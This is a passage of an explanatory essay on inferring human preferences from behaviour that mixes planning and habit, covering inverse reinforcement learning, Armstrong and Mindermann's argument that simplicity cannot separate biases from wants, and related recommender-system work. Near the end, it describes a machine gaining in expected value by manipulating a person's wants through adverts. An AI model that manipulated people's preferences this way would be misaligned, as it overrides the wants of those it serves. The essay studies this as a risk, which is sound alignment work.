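An algorithm could use the multiple-system model by replacing the single value in Boltzmann choice with the weighted average of planned and stored values from the two-step task. It would then look for the utilities that make the person's choices most likely, as before. But it would also need to know the weight, which laboratory studies measure in tasks where the experimenter already knows the payoffs.

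### The likelihood

With Pavlovian valuation left out, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a in s) ∝ exp(β × [w × Q_MB(s, a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(s, a)])

The algorithm calculates the model-based value, Q_MB, from the person's current utilities. It reconstructs the model-free value, Q_MF, by applying the usual prediction-error update to each outcome in the person's history, in order, with the outcome's unknown utility in place of a known reward. For each guess at the utilities, w, β and the learning rate α, it multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices together and weights the product by a prior.

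*Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* fits this formula to rats' choices and adds a term for the tendency to repeat the last action. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives the full update for the two-step task. The update changes the value of the first choice based partly on the value of the second and partly on the final reward.

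In the laboratory, the experimenter decides what the outcomes are worth. Daw and colleagues counted a coin as 1 and no coin as 0, and fitted seven numbers to each person's choices: w, two rationality parameters, two learning rates, the direct influence of the final reward on the first choice, and the tendency to repeat. Someone trying to learn a person's utilities must estimate all seven, plus at least one more for each outcome. Standard inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming, as Rawat and Rust describe, that people maximise expected reward apart from random shocks, which amounts to setting w to 1.

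In the formula, the person's present utilities affect planning and their past utilities affect the stored values, so the algorithm needs w mainly when what the person wants has changed.

### Pressing for food that makes you ill

Suppose a person has often pressed a lever for food worth 1 to them, so the stored value of pressing is 1. The food now makes them ill, and they know it, so its utility is −1. Doing nothing is worth 0, w is 0.4 and β is 5. The experimenter delivers no food during the test, so the person can't learn from getting ill. (Unrewarded presses would slowly lower the stored value, but for simplicity let it stay at 1.)

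The combined value of pressing is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the person presses with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.2)), or 73 percent.

An algorithm that knows β and treats inconsistency as random will infer that the food has a utility of +0.2. As with the commuter who overestimated the rain, more data only reinforce the error. After 10,000 choices, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.19 to 0.21. A machine that relied on this estimate would serve the person more of the food. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related danger. If people judge a situation by what it usually leads to, a reward learner can mistake a means for an end. In the paper's main example, even a slight confusion of the two causes severe misalignment.

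An algorithm that knows w can correct the error. It subtracts the habit's contribution of 0.6 from 0.2 and divides by 0.4, which gives −1. If it doesn't know w, it can only rearrange the combined value:

1 − w × (1 − u) = 0.2, so w × (1 − u) = 0.8

Each row of this table fits the 73 percent equally well:

| Assumed w | Inferred u | Pressing if distraction halves w | Pressing if the person only planned |
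|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 95% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.4 | −1 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | −3 | 95% | under 0.001% |

The choices do put an upper limit of 0.2 on u, because w can't exceed 1. The random-deviation estimate is therefore the most favourable one that the mixture allows.

### Does distracting the person help?

Distraction can make people rely less on planning and more on habit (Drummond and Niv, 2024). Suppose the person has to remember a list of numbers during the test, and this halves w to 0.2. The combined value of pressing rises to 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, and the person presses 95 percent of the time.

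This is good evidence of a habit. If distraction only made the person more careless, the rate of pressing would move towards 50 percent. Halving β, for example, would lower it from 73 to 62 percent.

However, the analyst still can't determine w from this result. With w halved, the equation becomes 1 − (w/2) × (1 − u) = 0.6, which again gives w × (1 − u) = 0.8. An analyst who didn't know the size of the effect could work out that distraction had halved w, but not whether w fell from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.4 to 0.2. An analyst who knew that w fell by 0.2 could solve for u, but would need a task with known payoffs to measure that drop.

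Raising w has the same limitation. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* compared L-DOPA, a drug the body turns into dopamine, with a placebo and found that the drug shifted people towards planning. If a drug multiplied w by 1.5, the lever test would again yield the same product.

The conclusion partly depends on how distraction works. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* uses a version of the model with a separate rationality parameter for each kind of value. In the lever test, the log odds of pressing are then

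β_MB × u + β_MF × 1

If distraction lowers β_MB and does not change β_MF, pressing can rise only if planning was reducing it, so u must be negative. If the model instead uses a single w, distraction also strengthens the habit, and pressing could rise even if u were slightly positive. Both versions fit the two percentages, so inferring the sign of u this way requires separate evidence that distraction leaves habits as strong as before.

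### Measuring the weight where payoffs are known

The most direct remedy is a calibration task. The person first does something like the two-step task, where the analyst knows the payoffs. The analyst fits w and β to those choices, then uses the same values for the lever.

Small errors in w change the inferred utility, u. If the task gives a w of 0.35 instead of 0.4, u is −1.3, and if it gives 0.45, u is −0.8. An analyst who knew only that half of people fall between 0.29 and 0.59, as in the original two-step experiment, would put u between −1.8 and −0.4. That range is wide, but it is entirely negative, which is enough to stop a machine from serving the food. If someone's true w were zero, their choices at the lever would reveal nothing about what they want now.

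Calibration assumes that w carries over from one situation to another. *Gambling Environment Exposure Increases Temporal Discounting but Improves Model-Based Control* reports that regular slot-machine gamblers relied much less on stored values in a gambling environment than in the comparison setting, but also discounted delayed rewards more steeply there. A w measured in a quiet laboratory would therefore have overestimated the influence of stored values on these gamblers' choices. Even the correct, lower w would not have shown that they had become more impatient. This adds to the previous section's doubts about how stable w is and whether it measures a second system.

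β is even harder to carry over because it has a unit. In the two-step experiment, the median β for the first choice was 5.19 per coin, with half of the participants between 2.8 and 7.5. To use such a figure for food, the analyst has to know how many coins the food was worth. Even with w fixed at 0.4, taking β to be 2.8 instead of 5 would change the inferred utility from −1 to about −0.6.

Both problems shrink if the analyst adds a known payoff to the lever itself. Suppose the experimenter announces a bonus for pressing that is worth m to the person. Planning takes the bonus into account at once, but the stored value doesn't, because the person has never received it. The combined value is therefore

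w × (u + m) + (1 − w) × 1 = 0.2 + w × m

and the effect of the bonus reveals w. Three observations would then be enough to work out all three unknowns:

- Before the food made the person ill, both systems valued pressing at 1. The person pressed 99.3 percent of the time, so the log odds were 5 and β is 5.
- After the change, the person presses 73 percent of the time, so the combined value is 0.2.
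- With a bonus worth 1, they press 95 percent of the time, so the combined value is 0.6. The bonus added 0.4, which means that w is 0.4 and u is −1.

If the person chose only by planning, the bonus would have raised pressing to 99.8 percent. The analyst still has to know what the bonus is worth compared with the original food, perhaps from choices between the two before the change. The person must also believe the announcement, and the announcement must not change the habit. If the promise of money directly strengthened the urge to press, the analyst would overestimate w and infer too high a value for the food.

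Another option is to find a condition in which the person only plans, so that w is 1. The experimenter might ask them in another room, with plenty of time, whether they want the lever connected. The last column of the table shows how well this would separate the candidates. The method also tolerates some error in w. If the true w were 0.9, the analyst would infer the combined value, −0.8, instead of −1. In this example, any condition that raises w above 0.5 gives the right sign. The size is harder to measure, because someone who almost never presses behaves much the same whether the food is worth −1 or −3. A bonus would help here too, by bringing the choice closer to even.

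*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), for example, assumes that when people use online platforms, a fully rational system decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive one decides for how long. An analyst who accepts this can infer what people want from what they open and ignore how long they stay. But many people open apps out of habit, so the decision that the paper treats as fully rational is also partly habitual.

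### Practice, speed and brain scans

A record of past practice would help the analyst work out the stored value. After n rewards of the same utility u_old, starting from zero, it is

u_old × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

so ten meals worth 1 leave a stored value of 0.89 if α is 0.2, but only 0.65 if α is 0.1. The analyst therefore needs the learning rate as well as the number of meals, and has to assume that the person learned from rewards. If habits come from repetition alone, the record shows how strong the habit is but not how much the person liked the food.

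Practice after the change is more informative. Suppose the experimenter does deliver the food, and the person gets ill each time. After k bad meals, the combined value is

u + (1 − w) × (1 − u) × (1 − α)^k

With α = 0.2, this falls from 0.2 to −0.04 after one meal and −0.61 after five, and pressing falls from 73 to 45 and then 5 percent. Eventually both systems assign the food a value of −1, and w no longer matters. The curve's final level gives u, the speed of its fall gives α, and its starting height gives w. But this method requires making someone ill several times, and a person who stops eating the food after two bad meals also stops learning and keeps part of the habit.

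Some algorithms infer rewards from the way behaviour changes during learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward function that best explains each update in a series of policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's states and actions as data, but assumes the observer knows the learning rule and learning rate. In both, the learner improves a single policy and has no separate planning system that could disagree with it. The guarantees in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* don't cover the lever test either, because a stored value doesn't become more accurate if the person never gets to test it.

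Time pressure works much like distraction, but its extreme case is useful. Someone with no time to plan would have a w of zero and press 99.3 percent of the time. From that rate the analyst could infer the stored value, and hence roughly what the food used to be worth, even if nobody recorded the training, but not what the food is worth now. The analyst would also have to assume that hurrying doesn't make the person more careless, and that assumption seems unlikely to hold.

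Response times could show when a person is planning. In the two-step task, people who know the map tend to react differently after a rare transition, and the gambling study treats this as a sign of model-based control. This inference assumes that people who notice the rare transition also use the map to choose, and Konovalov and Krajbich's mouse-tracking experiment casts doubt on that assumption. The lever has no rare transitions. A slow response there would mostly suggest that pressing and doing nothing were close in value, which helps estimate the combined 0.2 but not its two parts.

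Brain recordings would be most useful if some signal reflected only the planned (model-based) value of an outcome. The analyst could then compare the signal for the food with the signal for rewards of known value, such as money, and infer u without knowing w. This also assumes that the signal has the same scale for food and money. Daw and colleagues found both model-based and model-free value in the ventral striatum, so its signal would not be suitable.

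A scan might instead help estimate w. Across Daw and colleagues' 17 participants, the strength of the model-based signal accounted for 28 percent of the variance in w. Predicting w from the scan would still leave about 85 percent of the original spread (the square root of 0.72). Daw and colleagues calculated that signal from known payoffs, so a scan analysed this way can't replace knowing the payoffs.

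### The nearest existing algorithms

Nobody appears to have published an algorithm that infers the unknown utilities of someone who mixes planning with learned, stored values. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum to simulate social media users whose rewards the researchers chose, and studies how different recommendation systems affect those users. The paper's system learns from whether users accept its recommendations and doesn't try to infer their rewards.

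The closest inverse method comes from Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and reflective. System 2 makes the choice but pays a cost for departing from what system 1 would do. For a single choice, the person picks the action a with the highest

r₂(a) − ψ × [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

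where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a* is system 1's favourite action and ψ sets the cost of self-control. A doughnut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. The doughnut therefore scores −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. If they are choosing for tomorrow, and system 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2 (γ₁ < γ₂), the limit rises to 2γ₂/γ₁. Someone with ψ between the two limits eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

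Peysakhovich then placed both snacks on a grid, with γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5, and simulated 50 walks from every starting square. People who started near the doughnut ate it, while those who started in the corner took a detour around it to reach the kale. They passed one step away from the doughnut if system 1 accounted for system 2's later resistance, and stayed much farther away if it didn't.

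Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred from these walks that the people liked doughnuts, because only a positive reward could explain why they ate one when it was close. As with the lever, the inferred reward had the wrong sign. The two-system algorithm correctly inferred that only system 1 liked doughnuts, provided its assumption about system 1's foresight was right. With the wrong assumption, it still ranked the snacks correctly in one of the two cases.

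This algorithm can separate the two systems because distance changes their relative influence. At a delay of d steps, the smoothie's advantage in a single choice between the snacks is

2 × 0.99^d − 5 × 0.6^d

which is −3 for an immediate choice, −1.02 at one step and +0.16 at two. An analyst who knows the discount factors and measures the advantage at two delays has two equations, and can solve them for system 2's preference (2) and system 1's pull (5). Peysakhovich gave the algorithm the true discount factors. If the analyst took γ₁ to be 0.7, the first two measurements would give a preference of 3.7 instead of 2. In this method, delay does the job that the bonus does at the lever, and the discount factors play the part of the known payoff.

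However, both of Peysakhovich's systems plan, and both have fixed rewards. System 1's liking for doughnuts is a lasting taste rather than a leftover from past experience. If such a system disliked getting ill, it would stop pressing the lever as soon as it knew the food caused illness. Peysakhovich lists a model-free system 1 as a direction for future work. Even the existing model was hard to fit because ordinary search methods got stuck on poor solutions. The experiment also involved no real people.

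Designers of recommendation systems have worked on a similar problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user who stays on a platform whenever the next item tempts their impulsive system. Otherwise, their reflective system decides whether to stay. A long session could then mean either that the user is enjoying the content or that they can't stop. Two groups have since tried to distinguish these cases by adding another kind of data.

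Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, add ratings. A user chooses the item with the highest λu + (1 − λ)v, where u is its lasting benefit and v its immediate appeal, and ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ because people reflect more when they rate. Subtracting one score from the other gives

rating score − choice score = (λ_rating − λ_choice) × (u − v)

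An item that does better in ratings than in choices must therefore have more benefit than appeal. For any single item, though, the analyst again learns only the product of that difference and the change in λ, so a big difference with a small change in λ looks the same as a small difference with a big change. To help separate the two, the method assumes that a few hidden traits of users and items explain all the scores.

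In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, recommendations based on the estimates gave users more benefit than four simpler methods did. Anwar and colleagues also used a database of 32 million film ratings, but it didn't record which films users had been offered. They simulated those choices, assumed that ratings reflected benefit alone, and then treated the fitted model as the truth when they compared recommendation methods. The comparison therefore can't show whether the estimated temptations were real.

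*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) models when users return to a recommender system. In the model, each session makes a return more likely through an impulsive effect that fades quickly and a benefit that fades slowly. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, return times are enough to separate the two effects, and they confirm this on synthetic data. But stored values have the opposite timing, because in the lever experiment planning responds to the illness at once, whereas the habit can last indefinitely. A method that treats the lasting effect as the true benefit would therefore mistake an old habit for a real preference. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour.

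An algorithm can also explain inconsistency without treating any of it as error. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as switching between several reward functions. Applied to the lever, such a method might infer that the person wants the food on some occasions and not on others.

### How much data would it need?

A general bias model doesn't require a theory of where errors come from, but it needs many more examples than the mixture model. Shah and colleagues used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to teach a network how simulated people planned. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to rewards, without first modelling how the person decides. The mixture model has only seven parameters, and about 200 trials give a rough estimate of them for one person. Some of these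 parameters may not affect choices at a simple lever.

The mixture instead requires information about what the person did and received in the past, when the outcomes changed, and what the person now believes each action leads to. If the person hasn't heard that the food is harmful, they will press the lever even if they only plan, and an algorithm without data on their beliefs will infer that they like getting ill or have a strong habit. A shop or an app may have years of purchases or clicks on record, but it rarely has information about what its customers believed or how much they enjoyed what they got.

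Even when w is known, the algorithm learns more slowly about a person who relies on habit. With w = 0.4, raising the food's utility u by 1 raises the combined value by only 0.4. The algorithm therefore needs about six times as many choices (1/0.4²) to estimate u as precisely as it would for a pure planner with the same combined value. At w = 0.1, it needs 100 times as many.

A general model can learn about framing, false beliefs and other errors that the mixture leaves out, if its training tasks include them. It would still have trouble with the lever if each training task were new to the person, because people have no habits in a task they have never done. To teach it about habits, researchers would have to let people practise for one set of payoffs, change the payoffs, and record what they did next. This experiment would also supply the known payoffs that the mixture model needs to estimate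 w.

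## Can choices alone show which part of behaviour is error?

To work out what the food at the lever was worth, the analyst needed a bonus of known value, a separate task with known payoffs, or a condition in which the person only planned. The choices at the lever provided none of these, and even a complete record of other choices would not make up for the missing information.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The analyst only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it entirely unsolved. The table already predicts the person perfectly, so the analyst can't use predictive accuracy to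 choose between two accounts of what the person wants. A machine that followed the table would repeat the person's mistakes. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano thinks writing one is probably no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

### Three explanations for a cup of coffee

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why the table isn't enough. Like Shah and colleagues, they describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy:

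p(R) = the person's policy

The planner contains everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including habits, false beliefs and impatience. The analyst sees only the policy and has to separate it into the planner and what the person wants.

Suppose a café offers someone coffee or tea every morning, and they always take coffee. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What a helpful machine would serve |
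|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann build the same three pairs for any policy, however complicated, each combining a set of preferences with a way of choosing. In the first, the person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation, so they never make a mistake. In the second, they want nothing, and in the third, they get every choice wrong. A person's choice of coffee also fits a more ordinary explanation, in which they slightly prefer tea but got used to coffee when the café's tea was bad.

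For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the rewards and always produces that policy. In the café, the person may prefer coffee, prefer tea or not care. A planner assigns a drink to each case, so there are 2³ = 8 planners and 24 pairs of planner and preference. Seeing the person take coffee rules out 12 pairs but leaves four planners for each preference. If all 24 pairs were equally likely at the start, each preference still has a probability of one-third.

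Ng and Russell's ambiguity, in which many rewards fit the behaviour of a perfect planner, mostly disappears if the analyst can watch the person in enough different environments. The ambiguity about which part of behaviour is error remains, because the planner may be odd in all of them. It can also lead to large losses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss in the café is 2, when the machine serves tea to someone for whom coffee is worth 1 and tea −1. A machine that tosses a coin loses 1 on average if the person strongly prefers either drink. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than 1, half of the worst case.

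### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

All three pairs look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler theories, the usual scientific response to contrived ones, doesn't work here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their first step shows that the three absurd pairs are almost as short as any pair that fits the behaviour. Adding a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") to a program for any fitting pair produces a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into an absurd pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. If the shortest fitting pair takes a million bits and the two instructions together take 50, no absurd pair needs more than 1,000,050 bits. The step makes the mild assumption that the programming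 language is a sensible one, and not, for example, one designed to give the right answer a one-letter name.

Even a small difference in length matters, however, because the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each additional bit. A pair that is 50 bits longer is about a million billion times less likely. If the reasonable pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wants and mistakes, were the shortest, a preference for simplicity would pick it over all three absurd ones, even though they are almost as short. The argument therefore works only if the reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and the three reasons they give vary in strength.

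Human biases are intricate. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include the size of every such effect. But any full description of the person's behaviour has to include them too, and the reasonable pair is rejected for its length only if a shorter full description exists.

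They also argue that the pair specifies which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which the behaviour alone does not. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is a better reason, but extra information doesn't always require a longer program. A program that prints the first two million digits of π can be almost as short as one that prints the first million. If a compact set of wants and biases generated someone's behaviour, describing them could be the shortest way to describe the behaviour.

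The last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, but few of them conclude that simplicity is a bad guide.

The conjecture may still be true. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour would probably resemble a brain, with many interacting parts, and there is no obvious reason for it to divide into one reward function and one planner. An analyst who looks for the simplest explanation might then find the right mechanism and still not know which parts of it are the person's wants.

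The reversed pair is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. It is made by changing the sign of every reward in the reasonable pair and having the planner treat the new rewards as it would have treated the old ones. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few bits longer or shorter. It isn't even clear which version is reversed, since a program that stores penalties and picks the lowest is about as long as one that stores rewards and picks the highest. A machine that maximised the stored numbers would help the person under one version and do them as much harm as possible under the other.

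*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason why this argument does not undermine physics, where a "law" that just lists every event also fits the data perfectly. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one and predict equally well. Evidence can also fail to separate two accounts of a person's preferences, but then a machine that acts on the wrong one could bring tea to someone who prefers coffee.

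Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If the measure also counts running time, the pair in which the person wants nothing is still close to the simplest, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but an analyst could get around this by dividing the situations into two groups and using one absurd pair in each.

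### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add "normative assumptions", claims about the reward or the planner that no amount of observed behaviour could establish. These assumptions determine what counts as a mistake.

Shah and colleagues tried two assumptions of this kind. Assuming that people are close to rational rules out the coffee drinker who always picks the worse drink, but it gives the wrong answer at the lever, where the person presses for harmful food 73 percent of the time. Assuming that some rewards are known lets the algorithm learn how the person plans. But someone must first decide what the person wanted in those tasks, and assume that they plan the same way in other tasks. Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing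 a city or running a company.

Economists make a similar assumption when they judge which policies are good for people. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes how they commonly treat choices that break the rules of rational choice as mistakes, then reconstruct what the person would have chosen without psychological interference. The paper argues that this treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The choices don't show that such an agent exists, or that its preferences would be consistent if it did.

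A more modest assumption is that people are right when they express regret. Suppose a person takes the coffee and then says, "I wish I'd had the tea." The remark is also behaviour, so it can't show by itself that the choice was an error. The person may want tea and have chosen badly, or they may want coffee and have spoken falsely. Assuming that expressed regret is always correct rules out the second explanation. *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, adds that the analyst can then favour simpler explanations. A planner that is rational about some things and anti-rational about others takes longer to describe than one that is rational throughout, so if what people say keeps matching what they do, the analyst can conclude that they are mostly rational. The assumption can be stated in one sentence even if the wants it reveals are complicated, a point that *Normative assumptions need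 not be complex* makes more generally.

Regret can mislead, since someone who sensibly turns down a bad bet may regret it when the bet wins. *Normative assumptions answers emotions and narratives* distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about the decision itself, as when people say they knew it was wrong at the time. Regret about the decision is better evidence of a mistake.

Nobody knows how many such assumptions an algorithm would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the algorithm generalises correctly. It can then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, because it can interpret them. Without the labels, it would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour. In the pessimistic one, biases and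 preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that anchoring, the effect of the irrelevant digits, is formally very close to a taste. Paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number is not so different from paying more for it on a cold day. The algorithm would then go wrong outside the labelled cases, and making it smarter wouldn't help, because the categories have no sharp boundary.

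There is some evidence for the optimistic view. The language model that Horter and colleagues used to judge answers recognised most biases reliably, presumably because people have written about them. But there were a few it could barely recognise, and the test included only biases that psychologists had already named.

In Armstrong's research agenda, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI system does most of the inference, but people supply the assumptions and the method for combining preferences. The agenda starts with comparisons people make in their thinking, such as wishing they were rich instead of poor, and defines these as preferences. The system gives each a weight, extends them to new situations and adds them up. Preferences about preferences can then change the weights.

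Suppose coffee gets 3 points for taste and tea gets 2 for sleep, so coffee wins, but the person wishes they cared more about sleep. If the system doubles the weight on sleep, tea wins by 4 to 3. If it raises the weight by only a tenth, coffee still wins. The person's choices don't determine which adjustment is right, so the designers have to decide or find a further preference that does.

### How people read each other

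People infer one another's preferences every day without much trouble, which might suggest that the problem is less difficult than the theorem implies. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) models how they do it. The model assumes that an observer expects Boltzmann choice and uses Bayes' rule to infer utilities from the choice. The utility of a bag of sweets is the sum of the utilities of the sweets in it. Suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2, with a 40 percent chance of 2. If someone takes sweet X when they could have had A or B, the chance that X is worth 2 to them rises to 56 percent. If they take a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet, the observer learns very little, because almost anyone would take the larger bag.

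In the first experiment, 85 students each ranked 47 choices shown on cards. About half saw choices between bags of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked sweet X. The others saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person tolerated shock X. The average ranking closely matched the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. With shocks, though, a rule based on one simple feature fitted more than half of the students better than the model did.

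The second experiment, with 160 people, included a case where two plausible clues conflict. Lee takes a bag with sweets X and A, and turns down two other bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes X alone, and turns down two single sweets. Lee gave up more sweets, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but also got A, which suggests a weaker one. Earlier theories included both clues but did not specify which should count for more. The model predicts that Rachel likes X more, and participants on average thought so too.

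In the third experiment, 30 people treated a repeated choice as better evidence of someone's preference than a single choice. They apparently assumed that people usually, but not always, pick what they like best. If people always did, repeating a choice would add no information.

These inferences are possible only because the observers assumed something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about each other's preferences must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes seeing preferences in someone as a stance people adopt to find out what would satisfy that person, rather than to predict what they will do.

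Agreement also doesn't show that the shared assumptions are correct. The choosers in Jern and colleagues' experiments were imaginary, as in the lunch study by Evans and colleagues. The participants in Jern and colleagues' experiments also didn't have to tell a bias from a preference. Those in the lunch study did, and they were almost evenly divided.

### Looking inside the person

The theorem is about behaviour, so it might not apply to evidence about what happens inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a hand that loses only if her opponent holds two particular cards. The opponent has been betting very confidently, and the player calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to her opponent, wants to flatter him by losing, and judges from his confidence that he has the two cards.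 What she wants in the first case is the exact opposite, in this hand, of what she wants in the second, but she calls in both.

An observer could tell the two cases apart by her reasoning. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent, while in the second she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below 50 percent. But the observer would have to know which signal in her brain represents her chance of winning, and brain signals aren't labelled with what they represent.

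Brain recordings could help with the lever in the same way. If they showed one signal for the planned value and another for the stored value, and the two together predicted pressing, the analyst could rule out planners that ignore values or always choose the worst option. With a reward of known value for comparison, the recordings might also resolve the ambiguity between w and u.

Suppose everyone accepts that w is 0.4, the planned value is −1 and the stored value is 1. One analyst says that the person doesn't want the food and presses for it out of habit. Another says that the person does want it and that planning gets in the way. Both analysts expect the same presses and the same scans, so no recording can settle their disagreement. The second view sounds perverse when the food makes people ill, though less so for someone who loves dancing but always talks themselves out of going. Choosing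 between the views requires an argument about which process should have authority over what the person gets.

### Testing people instead of watching them

An observer can also intervene and see how the person reacts. Biechy and colleagues simulated their slot-machine player who mistakes some losses for wins, and so behaves like an unbiased player at a more generous machine. They also simulated a way to detect a different bias. The players keep a range of beliefs about how often each machine pays. Before each play, they draw one plausible payout rate per machine from those beliefs and choose the machine with the highest rate. Biechy and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on 10,000 sequences of up to 800 plays from each type of player. When the misperception was constant, no classifier could tell the types apart more than 50 percent of the time.

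The more players with confirmation bias trust a machine, the more likely they are to see its losses as wins. As a result, after 1,000 plays they had missed out on 17 times as much reward as unbiased players by not using the best machine. An observer can detect the bias by forcing a run of losses on a trusted machine, because only biased players stay with it. If the observer could also make players keep playing during the test, 16 losses were enough to identify a player's type from the next choice with at least 95 percent accuracy, assuming that both types are equally common. When players could choose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased players had fewer forced losses, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1.

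This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Christiano's complete table already includes what a person would do after 16 losses in a row, and by the theorem even the whole table isn't enough. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that players want payouts, reason correctly from what they perceive, and have either this bias or none. Someone who is fond of a particular machine, or who suspects that the observer has rigged it and will soon stop, would also keep playing and be classified as biased. Biechy and colleagues mention habits, changing goals and attitudes to risk as other possible causes of behaviour. They also think that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that tests should never fabricate outcomes. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

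Letting a machine interfere with people's choices is also dangerous because it can change the behaviour it learns from. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert, their purchases could mean either that they now want it or that the advert has overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may gain by manipulating people even if it assigns the first explanation a very low probability. Suppose that leaving someone alone is worth 10 by their original wants. Manipulating them is worth nothing by those wants, but 1,000 by new ones that are very easy to satisfy. If the machine assigns only a 2 percent probability to the new wants being genuine, manipulation has an expected value of 20, so the machine will choose it over the 10 from leaving the person alone.

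## Are the model-based system's utilities the ones to keep?

Even if researchers could separate planned values from stored ones in everything a person does, they would still need a reason to make a machine acting for that person follow only the planned values. Muehlhauser and Helm thought there might be such a reason.

The case for keeping the model-based system's utilities is strongest in examples like the poisoned cheese, where planning accounts for the poison and the stored value doesn't. In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser describes the model-free and Pavlovian systems as ways of approximating full planning. When an approximation disagrees with the thing it approximates, the approximation is usually wrong. Muehlhauser also expected to side with planning on reflection, although an edit to the post changed "would embrace" to "might embrace".

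However, thinking a choice over is largely planning, so it may automatically favour planned values. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a similar problem for people whose choices reverse over time. Suppose the person who booked the gym class is asked on Sunday whether Sunday's choice or Friday's should count. They will probably pick Sunday's, but they are as far from the sofa as when they booked. Some people argue that distance protects against lapses of self-control, and others that a reward can only be properly appreciated in the moment. A judgement made at a distance can't settle that dispute. If the person still endorsed the class while lying on the sofa, that would be better evidence for Sunday's choice.

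### What planning might leave out

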